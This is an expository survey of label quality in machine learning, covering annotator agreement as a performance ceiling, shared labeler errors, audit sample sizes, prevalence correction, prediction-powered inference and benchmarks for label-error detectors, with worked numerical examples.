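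A model's own limits can be mistaken for a limit set by the labels, as in research on classifying recordings of brain activity (EEG) as normal or abnormal. Previous researchers had suggested a limit of about 90% accuracy because experts agree roughly that often. *Reaching the ceiling?* found that four kinds of neural network levelled off at 85% to 87% as the data and the models grew. It named imperfect agreement among experts as a possible cause, although the best published result on a standard test set was 89.8%.

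Zhu, Kandasamy and colleagues (2024), in *Window Stacking Meta-Models for Clinical EEG Classification*, raised accuracy on the standard test set to 99.0%. Earlier researchers had cut each recording into short windows and given every window the label of the whole recording. This created wrong training labels, because an abnormal recording may contain many normal windows. Those researchers usually averaged a model's predictions over the windows, while Zhu and colleagues trained a second model to combine them.

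The same method reached 86.7% on a larger collection, a result the team described as close to the ceiling that agreement was assumed to set. This is weak evidence of a limit, because the earlier ceiling had proved wrong. A program extracted the larger collection's labels from doctors' reports, so some of the model's apparent mistakes may be due to wrong labels.

### The real ceiling is hard to locate

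On any one item, a model can match its annotators at most max p(y) of the time, where max p(y) is the share of people who choose the most popular label. Measuring this limit requires many labels per item, and most data sets have only a few.

Inoshita (2026), in *Bias-Corrected Ceilings of Emotion Predictability from Human Label Variation*, tried to estimate the limit on how well emotions can be predicted in GoEmotions, a set of about 58,000 texts with an average of 3.4 annotators each. If all three annotators of a text choose "joy", the simplest estimate treats the label as certain, even though a fourth might disagree, so it underestimates the unavoidable error. Other estimates allow for opinions that the sample missed, and some also remove disagreement that seems to come from carelessness.

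A standard classifier failed to match a randomly chosen annotator on about 39% of the texts. Estimates of how much of that error was unavoidable ranged from 38% to 103%, depending on the method. At the top of that range, the classifier would have no room to improve (a share above 100% is impossible), and at the bottom, most of its errors would be fixable. The only conclusion that held under all the methods was that at least about 33% of the error was unavoidable. Estimates for other tasks varied less by method, from about 36% to 67% for irony and from 41% to 64% for offensive language.

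Agreement limits scores more strictly when the test labels are majority votes on disputed items. Elangovan, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of AI Expertise Under Uncertainty*, calculate that if experts choose the majority label 60% of the time, another expert's expected accuracy is also 60%. That expert has about a 1 in 60,000 chance of matching the majority on at least 80 of 100 items. A model does no better if expert opinion really is split 60 to 40. When five votes on such items come out 3 to 2, 40% of those majorities go to the label that fewer experts favour overall, so a model that always picks the more popular label matches the majority only 60% of the time.

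Disagreement among the reference labels can hide large differences between good and bad systems. In one study, five radiologists each labelled 500 chest X-rays, and the researchers used those labels to compare Gemini 3 with three other radiologists. On whether an X-ray showed a medical device, such as a tube, the three radiologists' average F1 was 0.98 when the reference labels were unanimous and 0.72 when they were split 3 to 2. Gemini 3 scored 0.76 on the unanimous X-rays, much worse than the radiologists, but its 0.75 on the split ones made it look slightly better than them. Across all the conditions, an older model, Gemini 2.5, also looked better than Gemini 3 on the split X-rays.

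Elangovan and colleagues suggest that the model in Richie and colleagues' simulation may have beaten the annotators by chance, since each test set had only 100 items. Chance can explain the results of single runs, but not an average gap of 0.09 over 100 runs.

A model can look better than people when its agreement with their majority vote or average is compared with the agreement between individuals. A majority vote or an average contains fewer random errors than one person's label, so it is easier to match. In *A Think Block Is Conditioning, Not a Plan* (2026), four people rated 168 images, with an average kappa of 0.53 between pairs. An LLM judge had a kappa of 0.53 to 0.58 with each person, but 0.73 with their majority. In *SciFigQual-Bench* (2026), a model's ratings of scientific figures were within one point of the average human rating 93.4% of the time, while pairs of people were within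 one point of each other 71.5% of the time. The researchers warn that this does not show the model is better than people.

### Random disagreement and overused labels

All these scores compare a model's output with labels that may be wrong. The true labels of a real data set are unknown, so Reidsma and Carletta simulated a data set in 2008 to find out how much the measured score differs from the true one. They generated 3,000 items, each with one of five labels and a single feature that could take five values. Each label accounted for 17% to 25% of the items. They repeated the experiment at eight strengths of the relationship between feature and label, from very weak to very strong.

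For each strength, they produced 200 corrupted versions of the labels, with kappas from 0 to 1. They trained a neural network on 2,000 corrupted labels and tested it on the other 1,000 items, first against the corrupted labels, as a real project would, and then against the true ones.

When the errors were random, the network's true accuracy was higher than its measured accuracy. The errors contained no pattern to learn, so the network did not learn them even at very low kappas. But errors in the test labels caused some of its correct answers to be counted as wrong.

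The result reversed when the simulated annotators overused the least common label. The network learned to overuse it too, and its errors were scored as correct when they matched errors in the test labels. When the feature predicted the label very strongly, measured accuracy was too high only at kappas below about 0.55. When the relationship between feature and label was moderate or strong, measured accuracy was too high even at kappas that researchers usually tolerate. When the relationship was weak, measured accuracy could be too high at kappas above 0.8.

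Suppose the feature is almost useless for predicting the correct label, and the least common label, E, is correct for 17% of the items. Two annotators each mislabel a random tenth of the other items as E. Their kappa is still 0.81, which passes the usual threshold. But E is now the most common label, at 25%, so a model trained on these labels always predicts E. It matches 25% of the test labels, though only 17% of its predictions are correct.

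Reidsma and Carletta propose testing for such patterns by taking only the items on which two annotators disagree and checking whether one annotator's labels are associated with the other's. If one annotator often marks rhetorical questions as yes/no questions and the other labels both kinds correctly, the pair "yes/no" and "rhetorical" will be unusually common among the disagreements. An association means that the errors contain a pattern a model could learn.

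The test needs at least three labels. With only two, annotators who disagree have always chosen opposite labels, so the association is perfect whatever the cause. With more labels, the calculation must still account for the annotators never choosing the same label on the items where they disagree. For two labels, it is simpler to compare how often each annotator uses each one, a method that Reidsma and Carletta credit to earlier researchers. They also warn that finding no pattern does not prove there is none, especially if the annotators labelled few items in common. In complicated cases, they recommend a simulation like theirs with the kind and number of errors that the team suspects.

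### Agreement and performance in real data

Wilm, Bertram and colleagues (2020), in *How Many Annotators Do We Need?*, tested whether annotators who agree more produce better training data. Twelve veterinary pathologists separately marked dividing cells in 50 images of dog tumours. Each marked from 1,324 to 4,412 cells. The researchers trained the same kind of neural network on different pathologists' labels and tested the resulting networks against the majority vote of all twelve.

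| Training labels | Median F1 | Range |
|---|---|---|
| One pathologist | 0.726 | 0.625–0.763 |
| Majority of three, chosen at random | 0.750 | 0.728–0.769 |
| Majority of eleven, chosen at random | 0.763 | 0.746–0.769 |
| Majority of the three who agreed most with the twelve | 0.751 | 0.730–0.762 |
| Majority of the three who agreed least with the twelve | 0.756 | 0.753–0.760 |

Using three pathologists instead of one made the results better and more consistent, but adding eight more helped only slightly. Labels from the three pathologists who agreed least with the majority produced a model as good as labels from the three who agreed most, probably because majority voting removed many of their individual errors. With groups of seven or nine, the pathologists who agreed more had an advantage of about 0.01.

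Networks trained on a single pathologist's labels scored at most about 0.74, even when that pathologist scored much higher. The researchers attribute this limit to the simple network they used. The test labels came from the same twelve pathologists, so a mistake that most of them shared would not show up in these scores.

A study of emotions in fiction found usable model performance despite very low agreement between annotators. Ohman and Koufakou (2026), in *Quality and Agreement in Multilabel Emotion Annotation*, had three people mark emotions in 1,677 sentences of Hemingway's *The Old Man and the Sea*. Krippendorff's alpha ranged from 0.09 for trust to 0.28 for sadness. BERT, trained on the combined labels, reached an average F1 of 0.62, while the two most active annotators had an F1 of only 0.38 against each other. These two scores are hard to compare because the annotators were scored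 against each other's individual labels, while in the model's test a sentence counted as fearful if any annotator had marked fear.

One of the three annotators had labelled only 184 sentences. This annotator's F1 against the others was about 0.08 when blanks counted as "no emotion", but about 0.39 on the 184 sentences alone. Removing the annotator's labels lowered the model's F1 slightly, from 0.616 to 0.606. The study trained each model only once, and removing an annotator also changed the test labels, so this small difference may not come from the change in training labels. The two agreement figures show that very low agreement can come from missing labels, which labeling functions produce whenever they abstain.

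### When rules or models share mistakes

Most of this evidence comes from human annotators or simulations of them. None of these studies varied the agreement between rules or LLM annotators and measured the effect on a model trained on their labels.

The proof that a model can match labelers more often than they match each other applies to any group of labelers whose votes are random draws from the same pool, including LLM annotators. But when labelers share mistakes, how often the model matches their labels can differ greatly from its true accuracy. For example, the two labelers that share a word list were both right on 75% of the examples, both wrong on 15% and split on the other 10%. Suppose a model trained on their labels learns the word list's mistakes but not each labeler's random ones. The table compares this case with two labelers that agree equally often but make independent errors.

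| | Independent errors | Shared word list |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of each labeler | 95% | 80% |
| Agreement between labelers | 90% | 90% |
| Model's match with one labeler | 95% | 95% |
| Model's true accuracy | 100% | 85% |

A team with no gold labels can see only the two middle rows, which are the same in both cases. The model exceeds the supposed ceiling of 90% in both, but in the second case its true accuracy is lower than the agreement between the labelers.

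Reidsma and Carletta's turning points also assume that annotators make their mistakes independently. In the example with label E, each annotator changed a different random tenth of the labels, which lowered their kappa to 0.81. If both had changed the same labels, their kappa would be 1 and the model's measured accuracy would be just as inflated. The test for patterns would find nothing, because there would be no disagreements. It would also find nothing if the labels came from running the same hand-written rule twice, since the two runs would agree perfectly.

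An LLM's systematic errors can raise agreement. In *Knowing, and Saying It Only When Asked* (2026), a person and an LLM each judged 50 model answers on a five-label scale. The LLM never used two of the labels, so a classifier trained only on its judgements could not have learned them. On a two-class version of the scale, the person's kappa was 0.76 with the LLM and 0.68 with a second person.

Labels that people have checked can still contain an LLM's mistakes. In *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (2025), crowd workers sorted 200 quotes using 20 labels, and only some of the workers saw suggestions from an LLM. GPT-4 had an average F1 of 0.47 when measured against the labels of workers who saw no suggestions. The LLMs scored significantly higher when the test set used labels from workers who had reviewed LLM suggestions, although the models' answers were the same.

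High consistency can inflate comparisons between label sources in the same way. Sharma and colleagues tested each model on labels from its own source. They reported that one model trained on GPT-4's labels improved by 33.1% over its baseline, compared with 16.1% for a model trained on human labels, and took this as support for training on more consistent labels.

Agreement is more useful for comparing individual labelers or items than as a single score for a data set. In Lu and Smith's experiments, replacing the labels that changed between prompts closed most of the performance gap with training on gold labels. *Efficient Annotator Reliability Assessment with EffiARA* (Cook, Vasilakes and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that scores annotators by how well they agree with each other and with their own earlier labels, then gives more weight to labels from higher-scoring annotators. On a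 data set with low to moderate agreement, this raised average F1 from 0.691 to 0.740. With a panel of LLMs, the same method would give more weight to models that make the same mistakes, because they agree with one another most often.

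## How much human checking do machine-made labels still need?

Measuring the mistakes that labelers share usually takes some human checking. A few hundred checks are enough to estimate the noise rate of a data set of any size, but rare classes need many more.

### The audit sample

An *audit sample* is a small random part of the data that people check. Suppose they check 400 labels and find 32 wrong, or 8%. If p is the share of wrong labels and n the number of checks, the 95% margin of error is

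1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n) = 1.96 × √(0.08 × 0.92/400) = 2.7 points

The noise rate is therefore probably between 5.3% and 10.7%. The margin does not depend on the size of the data set, so 400 checks work as well for ten million labels as for ten thousand. Halving the margin takes four times as many checks. The formula fails when errors are very rare. If people find no errors in 400 labels, it gives a margin of zero, but the noise rate could still be as high as about 0.75%.

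The sample that people check must be random. Overall, 9% of the labels are wrong, but people would find 21% wrong (40 of 190) if they checked only the messages that the spam rule marked, and 6% (50 of 810) if they checked only the unmarked ones. People should also choose their own label before seeing the machine's, because the machine's label can influence theirs.

Rare classes need larger samples because a random sample contains few examples of them. In the mailbox where 20% of messages are spam, 400 random messages include about 80 spam messages, so the margin of error on the rule's 75% sensitivity is about 9 points. In the mailbox with 2% spam, 400 messages include only about eight spam messages, and the margin is 30 points. Finding 80 spam messages there would take about 4,000 checks. Precision takes fewer checks to measure because people can sample from just the messages that the rule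 marked as spam.

Some teams check labels in batches and stop when the result looks precise enough. This makes ordinary margins of error unreliable, because each look is another chance to stop on a lucky result. *Anytime-Valid Empirical Likelihood Inference from LLM Annotations with Adaptive Human Auditing* (2026) develops confidence intervals that remain valid however often the team looks.

### Checking where labelers disagree

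Labels are more likely to be wrong when two labelers disagree on them, so checking more of these labels can make an audit more precise. In *TamilEOT*, Santhoshkumar V (2026) labelled 18,485 pauses in Tamil telephone calls by whether the speaker had finished, which voice assistants need to know to avoid interrupting people.

A rule first labelled a pause "complete" if the other person then took over, and "incomplete" if the pause fell inside a segment of the written transcript. One person listened to 197 clips without seeing the labels, and agreed with 95.9% of the "complete" labels but only 44.4% of the "incomplete" ones. The segments showed where the transcriber had started a new line, so a pause inside one was poor evidence that the speaker had more to say.

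Seven LLMs that accept audio then labelled the same clips. Gemini 3.7 Flash agreed with the listener on 97.5% of them and relabelled the collection for $5.69. To estimate the accuracy of the new labels, Santhoshkumar V separated the clips where the LLM and the rule agreed from those where they disagreed.

| | Share of test clips | LLM's labels correct |
|---|---|---|
| LLM and rule agree | 62.3% | 99.3% |
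| LLM and rule disagree | 37.7% | 93.5% |

The overall accuracy is the weighted average, 0.623 × 99.3% + 0.377 × 93.5% = 97.1%. The weights correct for the difference between the share of disputed clips in the sample and the share in the full test set.

This estimate depends on very few errors. The percentages match one wrong label among 135 undisputed clips and four among 62 disputed ones, which gives a margin of about 2.5 points. The estimate may also be slightly too high, because the same 197 clips were used to choose the best of the seven LLMs.

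Checking about 126 disputed clips and 71 undisputed ones would have reduced the margin to 2.0 points. A simple random sample would need about 260 clips to match that. The undisputed clips still need some checks, because some of the unanimous labels in Kohli's panel were wrong.

### Correcting a count

If a team only wants to know how common a class is, it can correct the machine's count without correcting any individual label. Let θ be the true share of spam, a the rule's sensitivity and b its specificity. The share of messages that the rule marks is

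w = aθ + (1 − b)(1 − θ)

Solving for θ gives

θ = (w + b − 1) / (a + b − 1)

The spam rule marks 19% of messages, so the corrected share is (0.19 + 0.95 − 1) / (0.75 + 0.95 − 1) = 0.14 / 0.70 = 20%, which is the true share. In the mailbox with 2% spam, the rule marks 6.4% of messages, more than three times the true share, and the formula again gives the true share. Knowing only minimum values for a and b would give a range for θ, as in the bounds that Chen, Rambachan and Tamer derived.

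The formula comes from a 1978 paper by Rogan and Gladen on medical screening. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, apply it to LLMs that judge answers as correct or incorrect. They show that it remains valid when the checked items contain a different mix of classes from the rest of the data, so a team can collect extra examples of a rare class to measure sensitivity. They suggest checking about ten items of each class first, then dividing the remaining checks between the classes to make the confidence interval as short as possible.

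This flexibility depends on the labeler's error rates staying the same within each class. If the spam rule's sensitivity fell to 40%, the rule would mark only 12% of messages. Using the old sensitivity in the formula would then give an estimate of 10% spam, half the true share.

Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found that an LLM's error rates can change with the source of the answers it judges. When Mistral Large judged answers to biology questions, its a + b − 1 was 0.38 for answers from Qwen 2.5 7B but only 0.09 for answers from Gemma 3 12B. The formula divides by this number, so a value of 0.09 makes any error in the measured rates about eleven times larger. Using one set of error rates for both Qwen and Gemma led to a confident conclusion that the worse model was better. Fiedler recommends measuring a + b − 1 separately for each source before trusting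 a corrected estimate.

### Prediction-powered inference

The gold labels from an audit can also estimate the share of spam directly, without the rule. *Prediction-powered inference*, introduced by Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, combines the two sources. Let f be the machine-made label and Y the gold label, each 1 for spam and 0 otherwise. With N unchecked messages and n checked ones, the estimate is

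θ = (1/N) Σ f − (1/n) Σ (f − Y)

The first term is the machine's estimate on the unchecked data, and the second is its average error on the audit sample. Suppose the rule marks 19% of 100,000 unchecked messages as spam. In an audit of 400 others, it marks 78 as spam and people mark 83, so the rule's rate is 1.25 percentage points too low. The corrected estimate is 19% + 1.25% = 20.25%.

This works for any labeler, however bad, as long as the audit sample is random. It is more precise than counting the 83 spam messages when the machine's errors vary less than the labels. If the errors vary more, the machine-made labels make the estimate less precise. *PPI++* (2023) fixes this by multiplying f by a number λ in both terms and choosing λ to make the interval as short as possible. When λ is 0, the estimate uses only the human labels.

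The table gives each method's approximate margin of error for the share of spam in each of the two mailboxes, using 400 random gold labels and a very large number of machine-made ones.

| Method | 20% spam | 2% spam |
|---|---|---|
| Count the spam in the audit sample | ±3.9 points | ±1.4 points |
| Sensitivity–specificity correction | ±3.8 points | ±3.1 points |
| Prediction-powered, λ = 1 | ±2.9 points | ±2.2 points |
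| Prediction-powered, best λ | ±2.7 points | ±1.3 points |

When spam is rare, the sensitivity–specificity correction is much less precise than ignoring the rule, because a small error in the measured specificity changes the estimate a lot. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) derives general conditions under which prediction-powered estimates are more precise than the correction. The correction is still useful when the checked items are not a random sample of the data in question.

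If machine-made labels are plentiful, they reduce the number of gold labels needed by a fraction of about ρ², the squared correlation between machine-made and gold labels. ρ² is 0.51 in the first mailbox and 0.16 in the second, so the same rule saves about half the human work in one and a sixth in the other. *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) provides formulas for calculating in advance how many gold labels are needed. According to *Beyond Hard Labels* (2026), keeping an LLM's probability for each class, instead of only its top choice, can also change that number.

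Gao, Sicilia and Shi (2026), in *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?*, tested the approach on comparisons between machine translation systems, using human scores as the gold standard. Intervals based only on an LLM's scores were narrow, but they contained the true difference about 30% of the time instead of the intended 95%. The prediction-powered intervals contained it close to 95% of the time and were still shorter than those from human scores alone. With few human scores, however, the standard significance test could give false positives too often. The researchers propose a permutation test as a safer alternative for small samples.

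### How much a second LLM can save

A team can estimate the noise rate in the same way if a second LLM judges whether each label is right. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024) prove in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* that if the judge's verdicts are right no more often than the labels it judges, ρ² is at most 0.5, so the judge can at best halve the number of gold labels needed. This limit applies to every unbiased estimate based on randomly drawn gold labels and yes-or-no verdicts, however many verdicts the judge gives.

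Suppose 900 of 1,000 labels are right, and the judge correctly classifies 90% of the right labels and 90% of the wrong ones. It flags 90 of the 100 wrong labels, but also 90 of the 900 right ones, so half its flags are mistaken. The squared correlation (ρ²) between the judge's verdicts and the labels' actual correctness is 0.39, so a team would need about 244 gold labels instead of 400. A judge that approved every label would also be right 90% of the time, but it would not reduce the number of gold labels needed.

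Dorner and colleagues often measured smaller savings when they used leading LLMs from 2024 to judge other models' answers to multiple-choice questions and chat prompts. With yes-or-no verdicts, the saving reached half only when a leading model judged the much weaker Llama 2 7B. Using the judge's probabilities instead of its verdicts increased the saving slightly.

The maximum saving is larger when the judge is better than the labeler. If the judge makes a fifth as many mistakes, the proven maximum is a tenfold reduction in gold labels instead of a twofold one. A strong LLM could therefore save a lot of work when checking labels from a crude rule, but less when checking those from another strong LLM. Savings can also be larger on tasks where checking an answer is much easier than producing it.

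### Choosing what people check

The limit assumes that people check a random sample with equal probability for every item. Gligorić, Zrnic and colleagues (2025), in *Can Unconfident LLM Annotations Be Used for Confident Conclusions?*, instead use an LLM's stated confidence to choose what people label. Their method, *confidence-driven inference*, has four steps:

1. An LLM labels every text and states how likely each label is to be correct.
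2. People label some of the texts, and a small model learns from these to predict the LLM's error from its stated confidence.
3. Each remaining text gets a probability π of a human check, which is higher where the model predicts a larger error.
4. The estimate gives each human correction a weight of 1/π.

For an average over n texts, with Ĥ the LLM's label and H the human one, the formula is

θ = (1/n) Σ (λĤ + (H − λĤ) ξ/π)

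where ξ is 1 if a person labelled the text and 0 otherwise. A correction to a text that had a 10% chance of a check counts ten times, because it represents about nine similar texts that nobody checked. This keeps the estimate unbiased although people check hard cases more often.

The researchers tested the method with GPT-4o on public data sets that people had already labelled in full. They measured how much the LLM increased the value of 500 human labels. A gain of 30% means the 500 labels were as informative as 650 would have been without the LLM. The last column gives the share of intervals that contained the right answer when the LLM's labels replaced human ones entirely. The target was 90%.

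| Quantity | Gain, confidence-driven | Gain, random checks | LLM only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effect of hedging on politeness | 30% | −17% | 52% |
| Effect of "we" and "us" on politeness | 319% | −8% | 69% |
| Link between affirming words and climate stance | 103% | 14% | 0% |
| Share of left-leaning articles | 30% | 21% | 2% |
| Share of right-leaning articles | 64% | 61% | 90% |

Confidence-driven inference reduced the number of human labels needed by at least 25% on every task. However, the version with random checks always set λ to 1, so some of the difference may come from a better choice of λ rather than a better choice of texts. The two methods performed similarly on right-leaning articles.

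The climate result shows that labels still need checking even when the agreement score is good. The LLM's labels agreed with human labels more on this task than on any other, with a kappa of 0.57. But in the LLM's labels, headlines with words such as "expert" and "proven" were more likely to treat global warming as a serious concern, while the human labels showed the opposite.

The savings depend on the LLM's confidence matching its accuracy, which it did in these tests but apparently not in Lu and Smith's experiments. If the confidence scores are misleading, using them to choose which labels to check can be less precise than choosing at random.

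### Validating labels without people

Hansen (2026), in *Validating Large Language Model Annotations*, a Federal Reserve staff working paper, proposes a way to check LLM labels when no reliable human labels exist. The LLM labels a text and then writes new texts from the label. If the new texts resemble the original closely enough, the label passes. Two further conditions guard against circular reasoning:

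- *Back-translation*: when the LLM labels the texts it wrote, it must return the label it started from at least 90% of the time.
- *Separation*: texts written for different labels must not resemble one another too closely.

Hansen measured resemblance with an embedding model, which turns texts into lists of numbers that can be compared. Claude Sonnet 4.5 labelled a passage from a bank's annual report as negative, then wrote 100 negative passages, all of which were also labelled negative. Their average similarity to the original was 0.623, just above the cut-off of 0.620, so the label passed.

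The method can show that a task is badly defined. With five sentiment labels instead of three, only 5% to 7% of the "mostly negative" texts came back with the same label. Clarity labels failed on three of five passages.

Hansen acknowledges that one kind of error passes every test. If the LLM swaps "positive" and "negative" both when labelling and when writing, it will write a positive text from the label "negative", so the new text resembles the original. Back-translation returns the label the text was written from, and texts for the two labels remain distinct. The agreement equations have the same problem with reversed labels.

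Hansen considers this error highly unlikely because the two biases would have to cancel exactly. A complete swap is probably that unlikely, but a smaller misunderstanding shared by the model's labelling and writing is easier to imagine. For example, GPT-5.2 marked comments about border control as hostile far more often than people did. If it also wrote such comments when asked for hostile ones, its wrong labels could pass all three tests. The paper argues that an LLM uses the same parameters and learned representations for labelling and writing, which makes a shared misunderstanding more likely.

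The similarity measure is another weak point, because texts on the same topic resemble one another regardless of their label. For the bank passage, the texts written for the two wrong labels still had similarities of 0.58 and 0.60 to the negative ones. The test also can't check labels for texts that an LLM refuses to write, such as hate speech.

Hansen compared the method with human labels on 200 sentences from financial news. The LLM disagreed with the human annotators on 36, all of which the annotators had labelled neutral. The tests accepted at least about half of the LLM's labels for these. Hansen argues that the LLM detected effects on share prices that people had missed, and the published examples make this plausible. But an LLM biased towards good news, both when labelling and when writing, could produce the same result.

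## Can label-quality measures serve as benchmarks?

A benchmark is a fixed test on which people compare methods or products. There could be two kinds of benchmark for label quality. One would rank error detectors, such as confident learning, by how well they find wrong labels. The other would rank labelers or finished data sets by a quality score, such as agreement with people, so that a team could choose between sources of labels. Both must meet the same four requirements.

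| Requirement | Ranking error detectors | Ranking labelers or data sets |
|---|---|---|
| Known truth | Someone knows which labels are wrong | The reference labels are more accurate than the labels they score |
| Realistic errors | The wrong labels resemble those that the detector will meet in use | The reference does not share the labelers' mistakes |
| Comparability across tasks | A score means the same on every data set | An agreement of 0.7 means the same on an easy task as on a hard one |
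| Match with downstream models | The better detector leads to the better trained model | The labels with the higher score train the better model |

### Testing detectors on planted errors

Researchers can test a detector by having experts check the labels it flags. Goswami, Sanil and colleagues (2023) point out in *AQuA* that this is expensive and measures only precision, because the experts never see the errors the detector missed. Most researchers therefore change some labels themselves and test whether the detector finds the changes.

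AQuA applied this procedure to 17 public data sets of images, text, tables and time series. Before it, each study had chosen its own data and metrics. Goswami and colleagues changed 2%, 10% or 40% of the training labels, either uniformly at random or with a probability that depended on the class or the example. They compared four detectors:

- Confident learning
- AUM, which tracks each example's logit margin during training
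- CINCER, which uses a similar signal and also shows the user training examples that contradict a suspicious label
- SimiFeat, which compares each label with the labels of the most similar examples

SimiFeat was the best overall at finding the changed labels, with CINCER close behind and confident learning last.

The metric makes this ranking hard to interpret. Weighted F1 averages the F1 scores for the wrong labels and the right labels, weighting each by the number of such labels. A detector that never flags anything would score 97% when 2% of the labels are wrong, 85% when 10% are and 45% when 40% are, or 75.8% on average. When labels were changed uniformly at random, AUM scored between 75.0% and 76.0% on 15 of 16 data sets, so it probably flagged almost nothing. Confident learning ranked below AUM, and on 14 of the 16 data sets it scored lower than a detector that flags nothing would have.

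The reference labels used to test a detector can also be wrong. Goswami and colleagues cite an estimate that at least 3.3% of the labels in ten popular benchmarks are wrong. If researchers change another 2% to test a detector, a perfect detector would flag about 5.3% of the labels, but the benchmark would count only the 2% as errors, so the detector's measured precision would be about 38%.

Finding more label errors did not reliably lead to a better classifier. The table shows weighted F1 scores for a data set of beans labelled by variety, with uniformly random label changes. For the last column, the researchers removed the flagged examples and trained a classifier on the rest.

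| Detector | Finding the changed labels | Classifier trained afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| No detector | – | 89.5 |
| AUM | 75.7 | 90.9 |
| CINCER | 91.6 | 91.4 |
| SimiFeat | 82.2 | 78.6 |
| Confident learning | 42.1 | 60.6 |

SimiFeat found the changes better than AUM did, but its classifier was 12 points worse. Across all the data sets, using AUM, CINCER or SimiFeat made no significant difference compared with leaving the wrong labels in.

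### From random flips to errors made by rules

Planted errors are convenient, but a team that uses labeling functions needs a detector that works on the errors rules make. In *Mislabeled examples detection viewed as probing machine learning models*, George, Nodet and colleagues (2024) compared the two kinds of error on the same examples. They collected 19 text and tabular data sets that had both gold and rule-made labels. The rules mislabelled between 3% and 50% of the examples. In a second version of each data set, they gave each example a 30% chance of getting a random label.

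They then removed the examples that each detector trusted least and trained a classifier on the rest. This usually worked less well on the rules' errors than on random ones, because a model can learn a rule's mistakes, as with the spam rule. Detectors' results on the two versions were also not clearly correlated, so a ranking based on random flips is a poor guide to which detector to use on rule-made labels.

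The comparison does not fully separate the kind of error from the amount. With two classes, half of the random labels are correct by chance, so only about 15% of the labels were wrong, while the rules' noise rates varied widely. But a user who picks a detector from a published ranking faces differences in both the kind and the amount of error.

A detector's ability to rank wrong labels above right ones also correlated only mildly with the quality of the final classifier, possibly because most detectors removed too many examples of the rarer class, which are hard to learn and therefore look suspicious. The results also depended on using clean labels to choose how many examples to remove. When the researchers instead used validation data labelled by the same rules as the training data, the best setting was usually to remove nothing, because the rules made matching errors in both. A benchmark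 that tunes detectors on clean labels therefore overstates how useful they are to a team that has none.

Real errors with known corrections would be the best test material. Pickler and colleagues used several data sets of this kind, but *Benchmarking Instance-Dependent Label Noise with Controlled Corruptions* notes that such data sets give researchers little control over how the errors arise. As a compromise, it proposes corrupting the inputs in controlled ways to produce label errors that depend on the example.

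Hand-checked collections of real errors also tend to be small. *SALUS* (2026) looks for errors in benchmarks that pair a question with the database query that answers it. Its test set has 298 tasks that people checked for correctness. Removing any one type of evidence lowered the system's F1 by at most 0.044, a difference that a few tasks could produce in a set of this size.

Neither AQuA nor George and colleagues' benchmark includes labels from LLM annotators. Chen and colleagues' TRIVIA+ data set contains an LLM judge's errors, but they used it to test how models learn from wrong labels, not how well detectors find them.

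### High accuracy with few errors found

LLMs that check labels need a benchmark, but accuracy can mislead because most labels in a finished data set are right. *LLM Validation Makes Minimal-Pair Benchmarks Easier for Language Models* (2026) tested LLM checkers on BLiMP, a set of sentence pairs in which one sentence is supposed to be grammatical and the other not. Human judges did not support the label for 5.5% of the pairs.

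| Checker | Accuracy | Share of bad pairs found | F1 for bad pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flag nothing | 94.5% | 0% | 0 |
| Panel of three LLMs | 94.9% | 11% | 0.16 |
| Panel of three people | 91.9% | 46% | 0.33 |

The LLM panel had the highest accuracy of the three, although it found only a ninth of the bad pairs. Its F1 score was about half the people's.

*Beyond Consensus* (2025) found the same imbalance when 14 LLMs checked labels. The models unanimously accepted 58% of the valid labels, but unanimously rejected only 2% of the invalid ones. All 14 missed the same 26% of the invalid labels, so no way of combining their verdicts could have caught those. A benchmark for checkers should therefore separately report the share of invalid labels they catch and the share of valid labels they accept.

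### Scoring against a reference that contains errors

A benchmark for labelers compares their labels with a reference, and errors in the reference change the scores. Suppose a diagnostic test has 95% sensitivity and 95% specificity. We score it on 10,000 patients, 1,000 of whom have the disease. The reference labels come from a labeler that is just as accurate and makes its errors independently of the test.

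| Patients | Number | Labelled as diseased | Labelled as diseased and positive on the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| With the disease | 1,000 | 950 | 902.5 |
| Without the disease | 9,000 | 450 | 22.5 |
| Total | 10,000 | 1,400 | 925 |

The test appears to catch 925 of 1,400 cases, a sensitivity of 66% instead of 95%. Almost a third of the "cases" are healthy patients with a wrong label, and the test loses points for being right about them. Its apparent specificity is 94.5%, which is nearly correct. In general, if the test has sensitivity a and specificity b, the labeler has a′ and b′, and the prevalence is π, then

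apparent sensitivity = [πaa′ + (1 − π)(1 − b)(1 − b′)] / [πa′ + (1 − π)(1 − b′)]

Chavoshi, Trivedi and colleagues (2025), in *Impact of Label Noise from Large Language Models Generated Annotations*, simulated this problem for hospitals that use an LLM to extract diagnoses from radiologists' reports and then test image models against those diagnoses. At 10% prevalence, a perfect image model appeared only 53% sensitive when the LLM had perfect sensitivity and 90% specificity. (The abstract gives the specificity as 95%, but the formula then yields an apparent sensitivity of 69%.) At 90% prevalence, a perfect model appeared only 53% specific when the LLM's sensitivity was 90%. Scores from two hospitals are therefore not comparable if the disease is more common in one of them, even if the LLM is equally accurate in both.

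Scoring labelers against a noisy reference can also put them in the wrong order. In the example with 10,000 patients, a perfect test would appear 68% sensitive, because it would match 950 of the 1,400 positive labels. A copy of the labeler, including its mistakes, would appear 100% sensitive, and a model trained on the labeler's output is close to being such a copy.

In *Evaluation Sovereignty in Metadata-Driven Classification*, Vasquez (2026) measured how scores on real data change with the reference labels. Models learned to assign subject categories to scientific records, using labels that a US government database had accumulated in normal use. Their F1 was about 0.64 on other labels from the database, but 0.37 on 1,000 records that Vasquez had reviewed by hand. For narrower subject terms, F1 fell from 0.54 to 0.03, partly because the scoring method was stricter. Vasquez was the only reviewer,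 so some of the gap may also reflect one person's reading of the categories.

Even a few errors in the reference labels can hide differences between good systems. *How many LLM-labelled rows does a decision encoder need* warns that a model within 3.5 points of a perfect score cannot be told apart from a perfect one, because a second LLM disputed 3.5% of the paper's test labels. *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?* (Vendrow, Vendrow and colleagues, 2025) revised examples from fifteen popular benchmarks to remove wrong labels and ambiguous questions. The leading LLMs of early 2025 still failed some simple tasks in the cleaned versions, including elementary mathematics problems. Errors in the original labels had obscured such failures.

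### People as the reference

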